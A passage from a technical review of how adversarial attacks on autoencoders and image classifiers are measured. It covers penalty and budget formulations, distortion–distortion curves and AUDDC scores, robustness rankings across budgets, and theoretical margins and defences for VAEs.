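With their best loss and randomly chosen target labels, the three methods had average L2 distortions of 3.41, 4.11 and 3.47. All three always succeeded, so their success rates would not show that the second method used about a fifth more distortion than the others.

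Pixel values in a stored image must also be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding to whole numbers slightly weakened their attacks because the perturbations were so small. Distortion and mismatch should therefore be measured after rounding.

The basic method for a fixed budget is projected gradient descent. The attacker takes a gradient step and then moves the perturbation back to the nearest point inside the budget. With an L∞ budget, the attacker clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. With an L2 budget, the attacker scales down the whole perturbation. For example, if ε is 3 and the perturbation has a norm of 4 after the step, the attacker multiplies every change by 0.75. Clipping the image to the valid pixel range afterwards cannot make any change larger, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

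Frank–Wolfe methods avoid the return step. At each iteration they find the allowed perturbation that lies furthest in the favourable direction of the gradient, and move part of the way towards it. Any point between two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so the attack never leaves the budget. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares several versions with standard attacks on classifiers, under different norms.

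### A penalty that starts at the budget

An attacker who optimises something other than the pixels may be unable to project at all. Shaar and colleagues, who adjusted a VAE's latent code to fool classifiers, faced this problem. Clipping the decoded picture and encoding it again would have disturbed the code, and no limit on the code corresponds neatly to a limit on the pixels. They added a penalty to the objective instead:

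λ × the average over all pixel values of max(0, |change| − ε).

The penalty is zero for any pixel whose perturbation is within the budget and grows with the excess beyond it. This makes the budget a soft limit, and the attacker has no reason to prefer a smaller perturbation within it.

The penalty weight λ determines how strictly the attack keeps to the budget. In the one-number example with a budget of 1.5, the penalty adds λ × max(0, δ − 1.5) to the squared gap. With λ = 10, the attack exceeds the budget and settles at δ = 1.75. With λ = 12 or more, it stops at exactly 1.5, because extra distortion at that point lowers the squared gap at a rate of 12, and the penalty rises at least as fast.

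Shaar and colleagues used a penalty weight of 10 and images of 256 by 256 pixels. If every pixel value exceeded the budget by 1/255, the penalty would rise by only about 0.04. A single pixel could exceed it by much more and barely raise the penalty, because the penalty averages the excess over nearly 200,000 values. When a paper uses a soft budget, readers need to know the size of the final perturbations as well as ε.

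### Weights and budgets that change during the attack

Newer solvers avoid a long search by adjusting the weight or the budget while the attack is running. In the Lagrangian approach that Ramirez and colleagues describe, the weight starts at zero, rises while the solution violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare. An attacker with an L2 budget could update it after each step with

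λ ← max(0, λ + η(‖δ‖ − ε)),

where η sets the speed of the adjustment. Ramirez and colleagues tested the approach on a network whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. With the weight updates, 15 of 20 values of η brought the network to within a percentage point of the target. None of the same 20 values worked as a fixed weight, although a finer search might have found one that did.

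The simple update can oscillate. Take the one-number example with neither term squared and a budget of 1.5. Any λ below 2 sends δ to 3, which is over the budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 2, δ drops to 0 and λ falls again. An augmented Lagrangian damps these swings by adding a term that grows with the square of the violation. Ramirez and colleagues used this kind of damping and found the right point on the quarter circle at every constraint level they tested.

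*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to find the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier. Penalty attacks work with many measures of distortion but are slow, while faster attacks are often tailored to a single measure. The paper's method works with many measures, and on three datasets it performed about as well as the best existing attacks with similar or less computation.

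The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack changes the budget, ε, instead of the weight. In each round described in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), the attack first adjusts ε, lowering it if the current picture fools the classifier, and then takes a projected gradient step within the new budget. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning this attack, ε starts at infinity so that it doesn't restrict the first steps. The attack searches for the smallest ε at which it can still succeed, much as bisection searches for a weight, but in a single run.

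Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested classifiers with a combination of these solvers, including FMN, the augmented Lagrangian attack and a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its budget. Each run took at most 500 steps, compared with the 200,000 that Carlini and Wagner used on each picture. No solver was best on every picture and model, so Scionis and colleagues kept the smallest perturbation that any solver found.

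FMN and the other minimum-norm attacks need a success test, so they do not apply directly to an autoencoder. With a threshold τ on the target mismatch, the problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to M(x + δ) ≤ τ.

In the one-number example, allowing a gap of 3 gives δ = 1.5, the same point as a budget of 1.5. Varying the allowed gap τ traces the same curve as varying the budget ε, including any parts that bulge upwards.

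### Which form suits which measurement

A budget is better for comparing models because it sets the same limit on perturbation size for each one. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual penalty with an L2 budget "to ensure more consistent comparisons". They attacked a standard VAE and one they had trained to be more robust, limiting the perturbation's L2 norm to 3 in both cases.

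A shared penalty weight can lead to different perturbation sizes for different models. In the one-number example, suppose a second encoder leaves its input unchanged, and both encoders have a target code 6 away. With both terms squared and λ = 4, the attack on the doubling encoder uses a perturbation of 1.5 and leaves a gap of 3, while the attack on the second uses 1.2 and leaves a gap of 4.8. The second model is more robust, but part of its advantage comes from the smaller perturbation. With a budget of 1.5 for both, the gaps are 3 and 4.5.

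A single budget can still give a misleading ranking, since one model may resist small perturbations better while another is better against large ones. Scionis and colleagues found that among 20 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied. An evaluator with no particular ε in mind should therefore test several.

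A minimum-norm attack or a bisection is a more direct way to find the smallest perturbation that succeeds, provided that the evaluator can define success. For a classifier, finding this perturbation for each picture also produces a whole curve, because the share of pictures that withstand any given ε is the share whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. A generative model needs a separate search for each threshold on the mismatch.

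A penalty is convenient for tracing the whole trade-off on a generative model because it works with ordinary optimisers and does not require the evaluator to define success or choose a range of distortions in advance. Ramirez and colleagues argue against penalties for strict requirements but accept them for balancing two quantities. However, sweeping the penalty weight λ covers the trade-off curve unevenly, even when the curve is convex. In the one-number example with both terms squared, perturbations between 10% and 90% of the full distance require λ between about 0.44 and 36, a range of just over six doublings. If an evaluator spaces the weights by powers of two from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, only about one in six falls in that range. The rest produce results near the ends of the curve, where the attack does almost nothing or almost reaches the target. Evenly spaced budgets cover the middle better and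 can also fill gaps left by a sweep over λ.

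## Measuring the trade-off curve and summarising it in one number

Varying the penalty weight produces a series of attacks on the same pair of pictures, from one that barely changes the kitten to one that nearly turns it into the bank request. Each attack can be plotted as a point on a graph of input distortion against target mismatch. Tabacof and colleagues drew such graphs in 2016, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues later named them distortion–distortion plots.

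### Drawing the curve

Tabacof and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Pick 25 pairs of pictures at random, each with an original and a target.
2. Attack each pair with 100 penalty weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) to 2²⁰ (about a million).
3. Measure the input distortion in the L2 norm.
4. Measure the target mismatch, also as an L2 distance. For a VAE, average it over 100 random samples.
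5. Rescale both distances so that different pairs can share a graph.

They did this for four models, a VAE and a plain autoencoder for each of MNIST and SVHN. Each model required 2,500 attacks.

The rescaling is necessary because some pairs are much further apart than others. A handwritten 3 already shares most of its strokes with an 8, so a perturbation that nearly completes that change might barely begin to turn a 1 into a 0. Tabacof and colleagues therefore framed each plot with limiting lines:

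- The left edge is zero distortion, and the top edge is the mismatch when there is no attack. That mismatch is the distance from the target to the model's reconstruction of the unaltered original.
- The bottom edge is the distance from the target to the model's own reconstruction of the target. This is the best result an attacker can expect.
- The right edge is the distance from the original to the target. With that much distortion, the attacker can submit the target itself.

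On the rescaled axes, the left and bottom edges are at 0 and the right and top edges are at 1. In symbols, with x for the original, t for the target and r for the model's reconstruction of whichever picture the subscript names (a for the doctored one),

rescaled distortion = ‖δ‖ / ‖t − x‖

rescaled mismatch = (‖r_a − t‖ − ‖r_t − t‖) / (‖r_x − t‖ − ‖r_t − t‖).

Suppose the original and the target are 10 apart. The model's reconstruction of the original is 9 from the target, and its reconstruction of the target is 2 from the target. An attack changes the input by 3 and brings the output to within 5.5 of the target. Its rescaled distortion is 3/10 = 0.3 and its rescaled mismatch is (5.5 − 2)/(9 − 2) = 0.5. The attack has covered half of the available distance with 30% of the distortion needed to replace the original with the target.

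The top and bottom edges are reference points, and a curve can cross them. A failed attack may push the output further from the target than it was at the start. An output attack may find a code that decodes to something closer to the target than the target's own code does, because the encoder does not always produce the best code.

The vertical scale also depends on the model's quality. If a badly trained autoencoder turned every picture into the same grey blur, the top and bottom edges would coincide and the rescaled mismatch would be undefined. In a slightly better model, the edges would be so close that small random variations in the output would look like large effects. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues adjusted each of their models until its reconstructions of unaltered pictures looked good.

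### The straight stretch and the hinge

Tabacof and colleagues found that as distortion increased, the mismatch curves fell in a nearly straight line, which they called a quasi-linear trade-off, and then went flat. They had hoped to see a sudden drop at some level of distortion, which would have let attackers get much closer to the target with little extra distortion. The hinge is the point where the curve flattens. There, the doctored picture has essentially the same code as the target, so more distortion brings no further gain. If the hinge is at 0.5, for example, each extra 0.1 of distortion lowers the mismatch by 0.2 until the hinge and has no effect after it.

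This pattern appeared with both kinds of autoencoder on both datasets, but Tabacof and colleagues judged it by eye and did not report how well a straight line fitted. Perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. By picking the weights by hand, they could find compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target.

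The attacker needs more distortion when the hinge is further to the right. By this measure, the VAEs were slightly more resistant than the plain autoencoders, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN models. The MNIST models also had a different architecture and a shorter code, so the dataset was not the only difference. But when Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tried both architectures on both datasets, MNIST was harder to attack in every case.

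### Computing the area under the curve

Reading hinges off dozens of curves by eye is slow and subjective, so Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues joined the rescaled points with straight lines and measured the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC) instead. An area near 1 means that the mismatch stayed high however much the attacker distorted the input.

The table extends the earlier example to a whole curve. Each strip's area is its width times the average of the mismatches at its two ends, for example 0.15 × (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.135.

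| Distortion | Mismatch | Rescaled distortion | Rescaled mismatch | Area of strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The strips add up to an AUDDC of about 0.30. The triangle under a straight line from (0, 1) to a hinge at (h, 0) has area h/2, which is also 0.30 when h = 0.6. The AUDDC is therefore about half the hinge distance when the curve is close to straight. The simplest VAE in the 2018 experiments scored 0.27 on MNIST under latent attacks, which would put the hinge near 0.54. Its score of 0.19 on SVHN would put the hinge near 0.38.

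An imaginary autoencoder that copies its input exactly gives a reference score of 0.5. The best attack on it moves the picture straight towards the target, and the output moves by the same amount, so the curve runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the AUDDC is 0.5. A lower score means that, on balance, the output moved towards the target faster than the input did, while a higher one means that the output lagged behind the input or that the attack missed a better perturbation.

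The score can also depend on whether and how the evaluator extends the curve past its last point. In the table the curve reaches zero, so extending it to the right edge adds nothing. But suppose an attack stalls at a distortion of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.8. The area up to that point is 0.27, the same score as the simple VAE on MNIST, although the attack has achieved far less. Extending the curve horizontally to the right edge raises the area to 0.83, while drawing a straight line to (1, 0), where the attacker submits the target itself, raises it to 0.55.

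Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues specify straight lines between the points but give no rule for what comes after the last one. Their highest scores reach 0.95, and a curve that never rises above 1 can enclose that area only if it covers at least 95% of the horizontal axis. Either their least restrained attacks distorted the input almost that much, or their code extended the curves past the last point.

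### Scores for six autoencoders

The 2018 experiments compared ordinary VAEs with DRAW, a VAE that uses a recurrent network to build an image over several steps. DRAW's attention mechanism lets it work on a small window of the image at each step. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested six models: a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE, and four versions of DRAW, with one or 16 steps and with or without attention. They trained each model on three datasets with two code sizes, and attacked both the latent code and the output, for a total of 72 combinations, or treatments.

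For each dataset they drew 20 pairs of pictures at random and used the same pairs for every model, so that no model had easier pairs. They attacked each pair with 50 penalty weights between 2⁻²⁰ and 2²⁰, and also with a weight of zero, which lets the attack ignore distortion. Every point was the average of 128 runs, and the whole experiment took more than nine million runs.

The table gives the average scores over the three datasets, multiplied by 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

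| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 ± 1 | 27 ± 1 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 ± 2 | 33 ± 3 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 ± 2 | 27 ± 2 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 ± 1 | 37 ± 2 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 ± 3 | 26 ± 1 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 ± 1 | 47 ± 3 |

Using 16 steps appears to defend strongly against latent attacks, but without attention the 16-step model does no better than the simplest VAE against output attacks. With attention it still does better than the simplest VAE, though its score drops from 95 under latent attacks to 47 under output attacks.

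An attacker with full access to the model can choose whichever attack works better, so the lower of the two scores matters for security. By that standard, DRAW with attention and 16 steps scores 47 and the simplest VAE scores 25, a ratio of less than two instead of nearly four. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also averaged the two attacks, which gives DRAW a score of 71 and overstates its robustness. The gap between DRAW's two scores, 95 and 47, may also mean that the latent attack was poorly optimised against this model.

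An analysis of variance (ANOVA) tested whether average scores differed by more than the variation within groups would explain. A follow-up test compared the models, datasets and attacks in pairs, and every difference was statistically significant. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the attacks may still have been too weak to measure the models' real resistance.

The scores are also partly inconsistent with Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that SVHN is the easiest dataset to attack and CelebA the hardest. Averaged over all models and attacks, SVHN has the lowest score, at 31, but MNIST has the highest, at 47, compared with 40 for CelebA. CelebA scores higher than MNIST only under latent attacks, by 49 to 47, and the confidence intervals overlap.

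Sun, Chen and Huang (2020) later used the AUDDC to test a defence in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*. They trained VAEs and DRAW models with an added penalty on the gradient of the reconstruction loss, to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. The column headings in their tables appear to be swapped, because they give the defended models larger gradients and lower scores, while the text describes the opposite. If the text is right, the defence raised the simple VAE's score on MNIST from 0.30 to 0.55 under latent attacks, close to the 0.5 of a model that copies its input. This fits their observation that the inputs that fooled the defended VAE already looked like the target.

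Their results also show that scores transfer poorly between papers. They took their model designs from the 2018 study, and their undefended VAE scored 0.30 under latent attacks on MNIST, close to the earlier 0.27. But DRAW with attention and 16 steps scored 0.69 under latent attacks and 0.36 under output attacks on MNIST, whereas Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues had reported 0.91 and 0.69. A new model's score is therefore most informative when compared with the scores of older models that the same team has attacked in the same way.

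### Why area and not slope

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to summarise each plot by the slope of a line fitted to its points. They preferred the area because it agreed better with their impression of which models had resisted the attacks.

A slope can miss the difference between an attack that succeeds and one that stalls. Suppose one model's curve falls in a straight line from (0, 1) to (0.3, 0) and then stays flat, while another's falls from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.7) and then stays flat. Before they level off, the curves have slopes of about −3.3 and −3, so the models look about equally vulnerable. But the areas under the curves are very different, at 0.15 and about 0.72. The slope of a line fitted to all the points would also depend on how many weights produced points on the flat part.

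A low AUDDC does not mean that an attack would fool anyone. A score of 0.25 corresponds to a hinge at 0.5, which is halfway to replacing the picture. In the 2018 experiments, a good likeness of the target always came with a visible change to the input. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues printed pictures for five random pairs from each dataset, with a single attack of medium strength for each pair, so readers cannot check the weaker attacks in the sweep.

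### Measuring similarity as people see it

L2 distance is a crude guide to visibility. Adding 0.05 to every pixel value makes a picture slightly brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting 0.05 makes it grainy. Both changes have the same L2 norm. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of two pictures, so it gives the grainy picture a lower score than the brighter one. The multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on shrunken copies of the pictures. On both measures, identical pictures score 1.

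Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, reported MS-SSIM for three comparisons:

- between the original and the doctored picture, where a high score means that the change is hard to see
- between the reconstructions of those two pictures, where a low score means that the attack damaged the output
- between the output and the model's reconstruction of the target, where a high score means that a targeted attack succeeded.

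They applied these to NVAE, a larger VAE that arranges its latent code in many layers, using 45 attacks on pictures of faces. The strongest attack aimed at the top two layers. Its altered pictures scored 0.97 for similarity to the originals, but their reconstructions scored only 0.25 for similarity to the originals' reconstructions and 0.65 for similarity to the targets' reconstructions. When the attack aimed at the top eight layers, the last two scores were 0.46 and 0.42, so the output stayed slightly closer to the original than to the target.

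These perturbations are much less conspicuous than those of 2018, but the outputs imitate the target only in broad features such as hairstyle, smile and the direction of the face. Kuzina and colleagues came closer to producing a convincing output from an unnoticed change, but did not fully achieve this. Their scores are also for a single perturbation limit, so they give only one point on the trade-off curve.

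*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) leaves out the similarity between original and doctored inputs because, it says, this value is the same for all models at a given attack radius. A shared radius sets the same limit on the norm for every model, but it does not guarantee the same MS-SSIM, as the brightness and grain example shows.

An evaluator can also compute an area from these measures, as Lu and Chen did in their study of attacks on the latent code. They used SSIM and LPIPS, a learned measure of perceived difference that is lower for more similar images. The reconstructions give no obvious limiting line for either measure, so they chose an SSIM of 0.4 and an LPIPS of 0.15. They then measured the area between each curve and its line, so the scores depend on where they set the lines.

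The ranking also depended on the choice of measure. Of three VAEs on CelebA, the one with the usual KL penalty was the most robust by LPIPS (0.134, against 0.122 and 0.115) but the least robust by SSIM (0.433, against 0.435 and 0.438). However, the SSIM scores are so close that their order may mean nothing.

### How rankings change with the budget

A success rate at a single budget is easier to explain than an area. An evaluator might report that 40% of attacks with an L2 norm of at most 3 brought the rescaled mismatch below 0.5. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a systematic review, lists both success rates and the AUDDC among the measures used for attacks on autoencoders. But a success rate depends on the budget and the threshold, and changing either can reverse a comparison.

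Suppose model A's curve falls in a straight line from (0, 1) to a hinge at (0.6, 0). Model B's curve falls in a straight line from (0, 1) to a mismatch of 0.5 at a distortion of 0.1, then in a shallower straight line to (1, 0). Both have an AUDDC of 0.30.

| Rescaled distortion | Mismatch, model A | Mismatch, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
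| 0.6 | 0 | 0.22 |

Model A is more robust at budgets below 0.4 and model B at budgets above 0.4. If people would notice any distortion larger than 0.1, model A is clearly the safer choice, but the AUDDC doesn't reflect this because most of the area comes from larger distortions. An evaluator who knows which distortions matter can average the mismatch over only those distortions. Between 0 and 0.1, the average is 0.92 for model A and 0.75 for model B.

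The clearest published reversals come from classifiers. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested four defended classifiers on CIFAR-10. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, the classifier trained on adversarial examples was the most robust, with an error rate of 38%. At 8/255 it was the least robust, at 92%. A classifier trained with a different robust loss had an error rate of 43% at the smaller budget and 73% at the larger one, where it was the most robust. Both budgets are within the usual range for this dataset, so a researcher could have justified either ranking. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed gave results for only one budget.

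They also proved that testing a few more budgets does not solve the problem in general. For any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier performs better at every budget in the first set and the other performs better at every budget in the second.

Lu and Chen found a similar reversal in a generative model. They trained a VAE's decoder on latent codes altered by up to 0.05. The resulting model withstood small attacks better than the ordinary VAE but did worse against larger ones when measured by SSIM, and it looked significantly more robust when measured by LPIPS. These attacks altered the latent code, so the result does not show that the same would happen with altered input images.

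The ranking of VAEs that clean images before classification can also change with perturbation size. In *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder* (2018), VAEs using patches of 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels protected better against small perturbations than one using 64 by 64 patches, but lost this advantage as the perturbations grew.

### Showing the whole curve

Publishing the curve lets readers see such crossings. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed this for classifiers, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used curves to compare 15 attacks and 16 defences. Scionis and colleagues treat the curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the horizontal axis until the attack always succeeds. The mean or median distance to an adversarial example can then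 summarise the curve in one number. The nearest equivalent for an autoencoder is the mean or median hinge.

These curves show the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly at each budget. An autoencoder has a mismatch for each pair instead, so the evaluator has to decide how to combine the pairs. The average curve can have a shape that no individual pair's curve has. If the curves fall in a straight line to a hinge at 0.2 for half the pairs and at 0.8 for the other half, the average curve bends at 0.2 and reaches zero only at 0.8. The average AUDDC is 0.25, the same as if every pair had a hinge at 0.5. Plotting the individual curves faintly behind the average would show that half the pairs are easy to attack, which neither the average AUDDC nor the final hinge of the average curve shows.

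Untargeted attacks need a different plot because, without a target, there is no right or bottom edge for the AUDDC's rescaling to use. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues plotted output damage, measured by L2 distance, against the L∞ budget, with 2,000 samples for each setting. They chose a range of budgets for each model to balance the attack's effect against its visibility. The range was 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE and 0.21 to 0.30 for DiffAE, an autoencoder that uses diffusion in its decoder. The plots serve their purpose of comparing attacks on the same model, but they don't show which model is more robust because the ranges do not overlap.

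### What to report

For someone else to interpret or repeat a measurement, the report should state:

- The norm, the pixel scale and the size of the pictures. Kuzina and colleagues limit the norm of each perturbation to 1 without saying which norm. They presumably mean L2, since an L∞ limit of 1 on pixel values from 0 to 1 would allow any picture at all.
- The distances behind the limiting lines, in original units. Rescaling cancels the pixel scale, but it also hides how large the perturbations were and how well the model reconstructs pictures without an attack.
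- The number of pairs, how the evaluator chose them and whether every model faced the same ones.
- The number of random samples or repeated attacks behind each point, and whether the point is their average or the best of them.
- The spread across pairs, as well as the average. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, 20 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05 around the mean. Halving that takes about 80 pairs.
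- The attack's objective, the optimiser, and the weights or budgets.
- The rule for extending the curve beyond its last point, if the report gives an area.

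## Why the curve is close to a straight line, and what can be guaranteed

Tabacof and colleagues compared their nearly straight autoencoder curves with curves from attacks on MNIST and SVHN classifiers, again varying the penalty weight. The probability that a classifier gave to the attacker's chosen label rose abruptly within a narrow range of distortion. They then converted each probability p into a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the classifier's last step of squeezing unlimited scores into the range from 0 to 1. The jump disappeared on this scale, and the logit increased roughly in proportion to the distortion.

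Suppose the logit starts at −6 and each unit of distortion adds 2. The probability is 0.2% with no distortion, 12% after two units, 50% after three, 88% after four and 98% after five. Most of the rise happens between two and four units, even though the logit increases at a constant rate.

The comparison suggests that classifiers and autoencoders respond to attacks in much the same way internally, and that a classifier's final step produces the apparent threshold. But the experiment used only simple networks and two datasets, and Tabacof and colleagues again judged by eye how straight the curve was. They left a theoretical explanation to later work.

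The MNIST autoencoder's decoder produced a probability for every pixel, so its output went through a similar squeezing, yet its curve was still nearly straight. One possible reason is that the L2 distance combines 784 pixels. If they switch between black and white at different levels of distortion, the many small jumps add up to a gradual change.

### The first-order account

For a small enough perturbation, the change in the latent code is approximately the encoder's Jacobian J times the perturbation:

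μ(x + δ) − μ(x) ≈ Jδ,

where μ(x) is the mean that the encoder outputs for picture x. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, built their analysis of VAEs on this approximation. They could concentrate on the mean because attacks acting only through the mean did much more damage than attacks acting only through the standard deviation.

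Under this approximation, doubling the perturbation doubles the change in the code. If the decoder is also close to linear, the change in the output doubles too. An attacker who pushes in one fixed direction towards the target then closes the same share of the gap between the output and the target with every unit of distortion, so the curve is a straight line.

The line bends if the encoder is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Suppose the encoder multiplies changes in one pixel by 4 and changes in another by 1, and the target code is 4 away in each direction. The full attack needs perturbations of 1 and 4, with an L2 norm of √17 ≈ 4.12. With a squared penalty, the attacker minimises

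(4 − 4δ₁)² + (4 − δ₂)² + λ(δ₁² + δ₂²),

and the solution is δ₁ = 16/(16 + λ) and δ₂ = 4/(1 + λ).

| λ | δ₁ | δ₂ | Norm, as a share of the full attack | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 13% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 27% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 54% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.20 | 81% | 86% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 100% | 100% |

The attacker exploits the sensitive direction first. At λ = 4, the attack has closed 80% of the gap in that direction but only 20% in the other. The length of the remaining gap falls by 2.9 per unit of distortion at the start and by about 1.0 near the end.

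A fully linear model can produce a curve that sags like this one, but never one that bulges upwards. The average of any two perturbations has a distortion no greater than the average of their distortions. In a linear model, its output is also halfway between their outputs, so its mismatch is at most the average of their mismatches. A bulge in a measured curve is therefore evidence that the network is not behaving linearly, or that the optimiser missed a better perturbation.

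The 2016 curves may look nearly straight because the directions the attacks used had similar sensitivities, or because the bend was too slight to notice by eye.

### Why the curve flattens, and where the approximation ends

The curve flattens at the hinge, where the doctored picture has the target's code. This usually happens before the attacker has replaced the whole picture, because many differences between pictures don't affect the code. If the two-pixel example had a third pixel that didn't affect the code, and the original and the target differed by 5 in that pixel, the two pictures would be √(1² + 4² + 5²) ≈ 6.48 apart, but the attacker would still need a distortion of only 4.12. The hinge would then be at 4.12/6.48 ≈ 0.64 on the rescaled axis.

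The first-order account is exact only for small perturbations. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear until the perturbation is large enough to switch one of its units on or off. Attacks that reach the hinge use much larger perturbations, which on MNIST are roughly half as large as the change needed to replace the image.

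For larger perturbations, the change in the code equals the perturbation multiplied by the average Jacobian along the straight path from x to x + δ. The change stays proportional to the perturbation only if that average changes little as the perturbation grows. The first-order account makes a straight line plausible, but only measurement can show whether the line stays straight all the way to the hinge.

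### How encoder noise creates a margin

The Jacobian also indicates how large a perturbation a VAE can tolerate. Any change to the input changes the output at least slightly, so Camuto and colleagues allow a tolerance r. They call a model r-robust to a perturbation if the output is more likely than not to stay within r of where it was:

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ½.

For a VAE, they measure the distance from the picture that the decoder produces from the mean code of the unaltered input. The margin for a picture is the size below which every perturbation meets this condition. They found that

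margin ≥ σ_min Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖J‖_F, approximately.

Here σ_min is the encoder's smallest standard deviation, and q is the probability that the output stays within r without an attack. ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 84% becomes about 1 and 50% becomes 0.

For the least favourable decoder, a flat boundary separates the codes that decode acceptably from those that do not. If 84% of the VAE's random codes for the picture fall on the acceptable side, moving the whole cloud of codes one standard deviation towards the boundary leaves only half of them there. This shift is smallest, and so easiest for the attacker, when the boundary is perpendicular to the direction with the least noise. Dividing the shift by the Jacobian norm converts it into a distance between pictures.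 With σ_min = 0.2, q = 84% and ‖J‖_F = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.4. Halving the Jacobian norm doubles this lower bound.

Camuto and colleagues compared this bound with margins they estimated by attacking five networks on 25 pictures. For each picture, they ran an untargeted attack to move the output as far as possible, and lowered the limit on the perturbation's norm until most of the sampled outputs stayed within r. The bound rose almost linearly with these estimates and looked fairly tight. However, a weak attack would overstate the margin, so the estimates do not prove that the bound holds.

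To test the role of noise, they trained MNIST models with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. With r = 4, equivalent to switching 16 pixels from black to white, the estimated margin grew with the added noise. They did not vary the Jacobian directly, because penalising its norm in training made the models worse at generating pictures.

A β-VAE changes both quantities. Its training multiplies the KL penalty by a constant β, and values above 1 push the encoder's distributions closer to the prior. As β increased from 0.1 to 1 to 10, the encoder variance rose, the Jacobian norm fell and the margins grew across the dataset. Captions in the paper's appendix describe the Jacobian norm as rising, but the main text and its figure show a fall. The evidence for larger margins is only as strong as the attack used to measure them, and later researchers have tried other attacks on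 β-VAEs.

The improvement also has a drawback, because more encoder noise spreads out the reconstructions even when nobody attacks. The smallest r for which the model can be r-robust therefore rises with both β and the added noise. As β grows without limit, the ideal encoder returns the prior for every picture, so no attack could change the output, but the decoder could not rebuild any picture either.

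### Penalising the gradient during training

Model builders can also try to reduce sensitivity directly, as Sun and colleagues did with their gradient penalty. The method, called double backpropagation, adds a term to the usual VAE loss:

reconstruction loss + KL penalty + w‖∇ₓ reconstruction loss‖².

The last term is the squared norm of the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to the input picture, and w is its weight. The method's name comes from its two backward passes through the network, one to compute this gradient and one to train the network to make the gradient smaller.

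The table gives the AUDDC under output attacks, which produced lower scores than latent attacks in every case. It corrects the paper's swapped column headings.

| Model | MNIST, without penalty | MNIST, with penalty | CelebA, without penalty | CelebA, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.277 | 0.447 | 0.238 | 0.369 |
| DRAW, 1 step | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.342 | 0.485 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 0.143 | 0.323 | 0.198 | 0.319 |
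| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.361 | 0.605 | 0.232 | 0.310 |

Every score rose, but reconstruction quality fell on MNIST, where the reconstruction loss increased by 15% to 36%. On CelebA, the loss changed by less than 4%.

The size of the gradient was a poor predictor of the improvement. For the simple VAE, the penalty reduced the gradient about 190-fold on MNIST and 18-fold on CelebA, but the AUDDC rose by 0.17 and 0.13 respectively. One reason may be that the penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which can be small even when the output is sensitive to the input. An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would have zero loss and a zero gradient everywhere, but its output would still change whenever the input did.

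The penalty also acts only at the training pictures. It puts no limit on what happens between them, where an attacker may look.

### A limit that holds for every input

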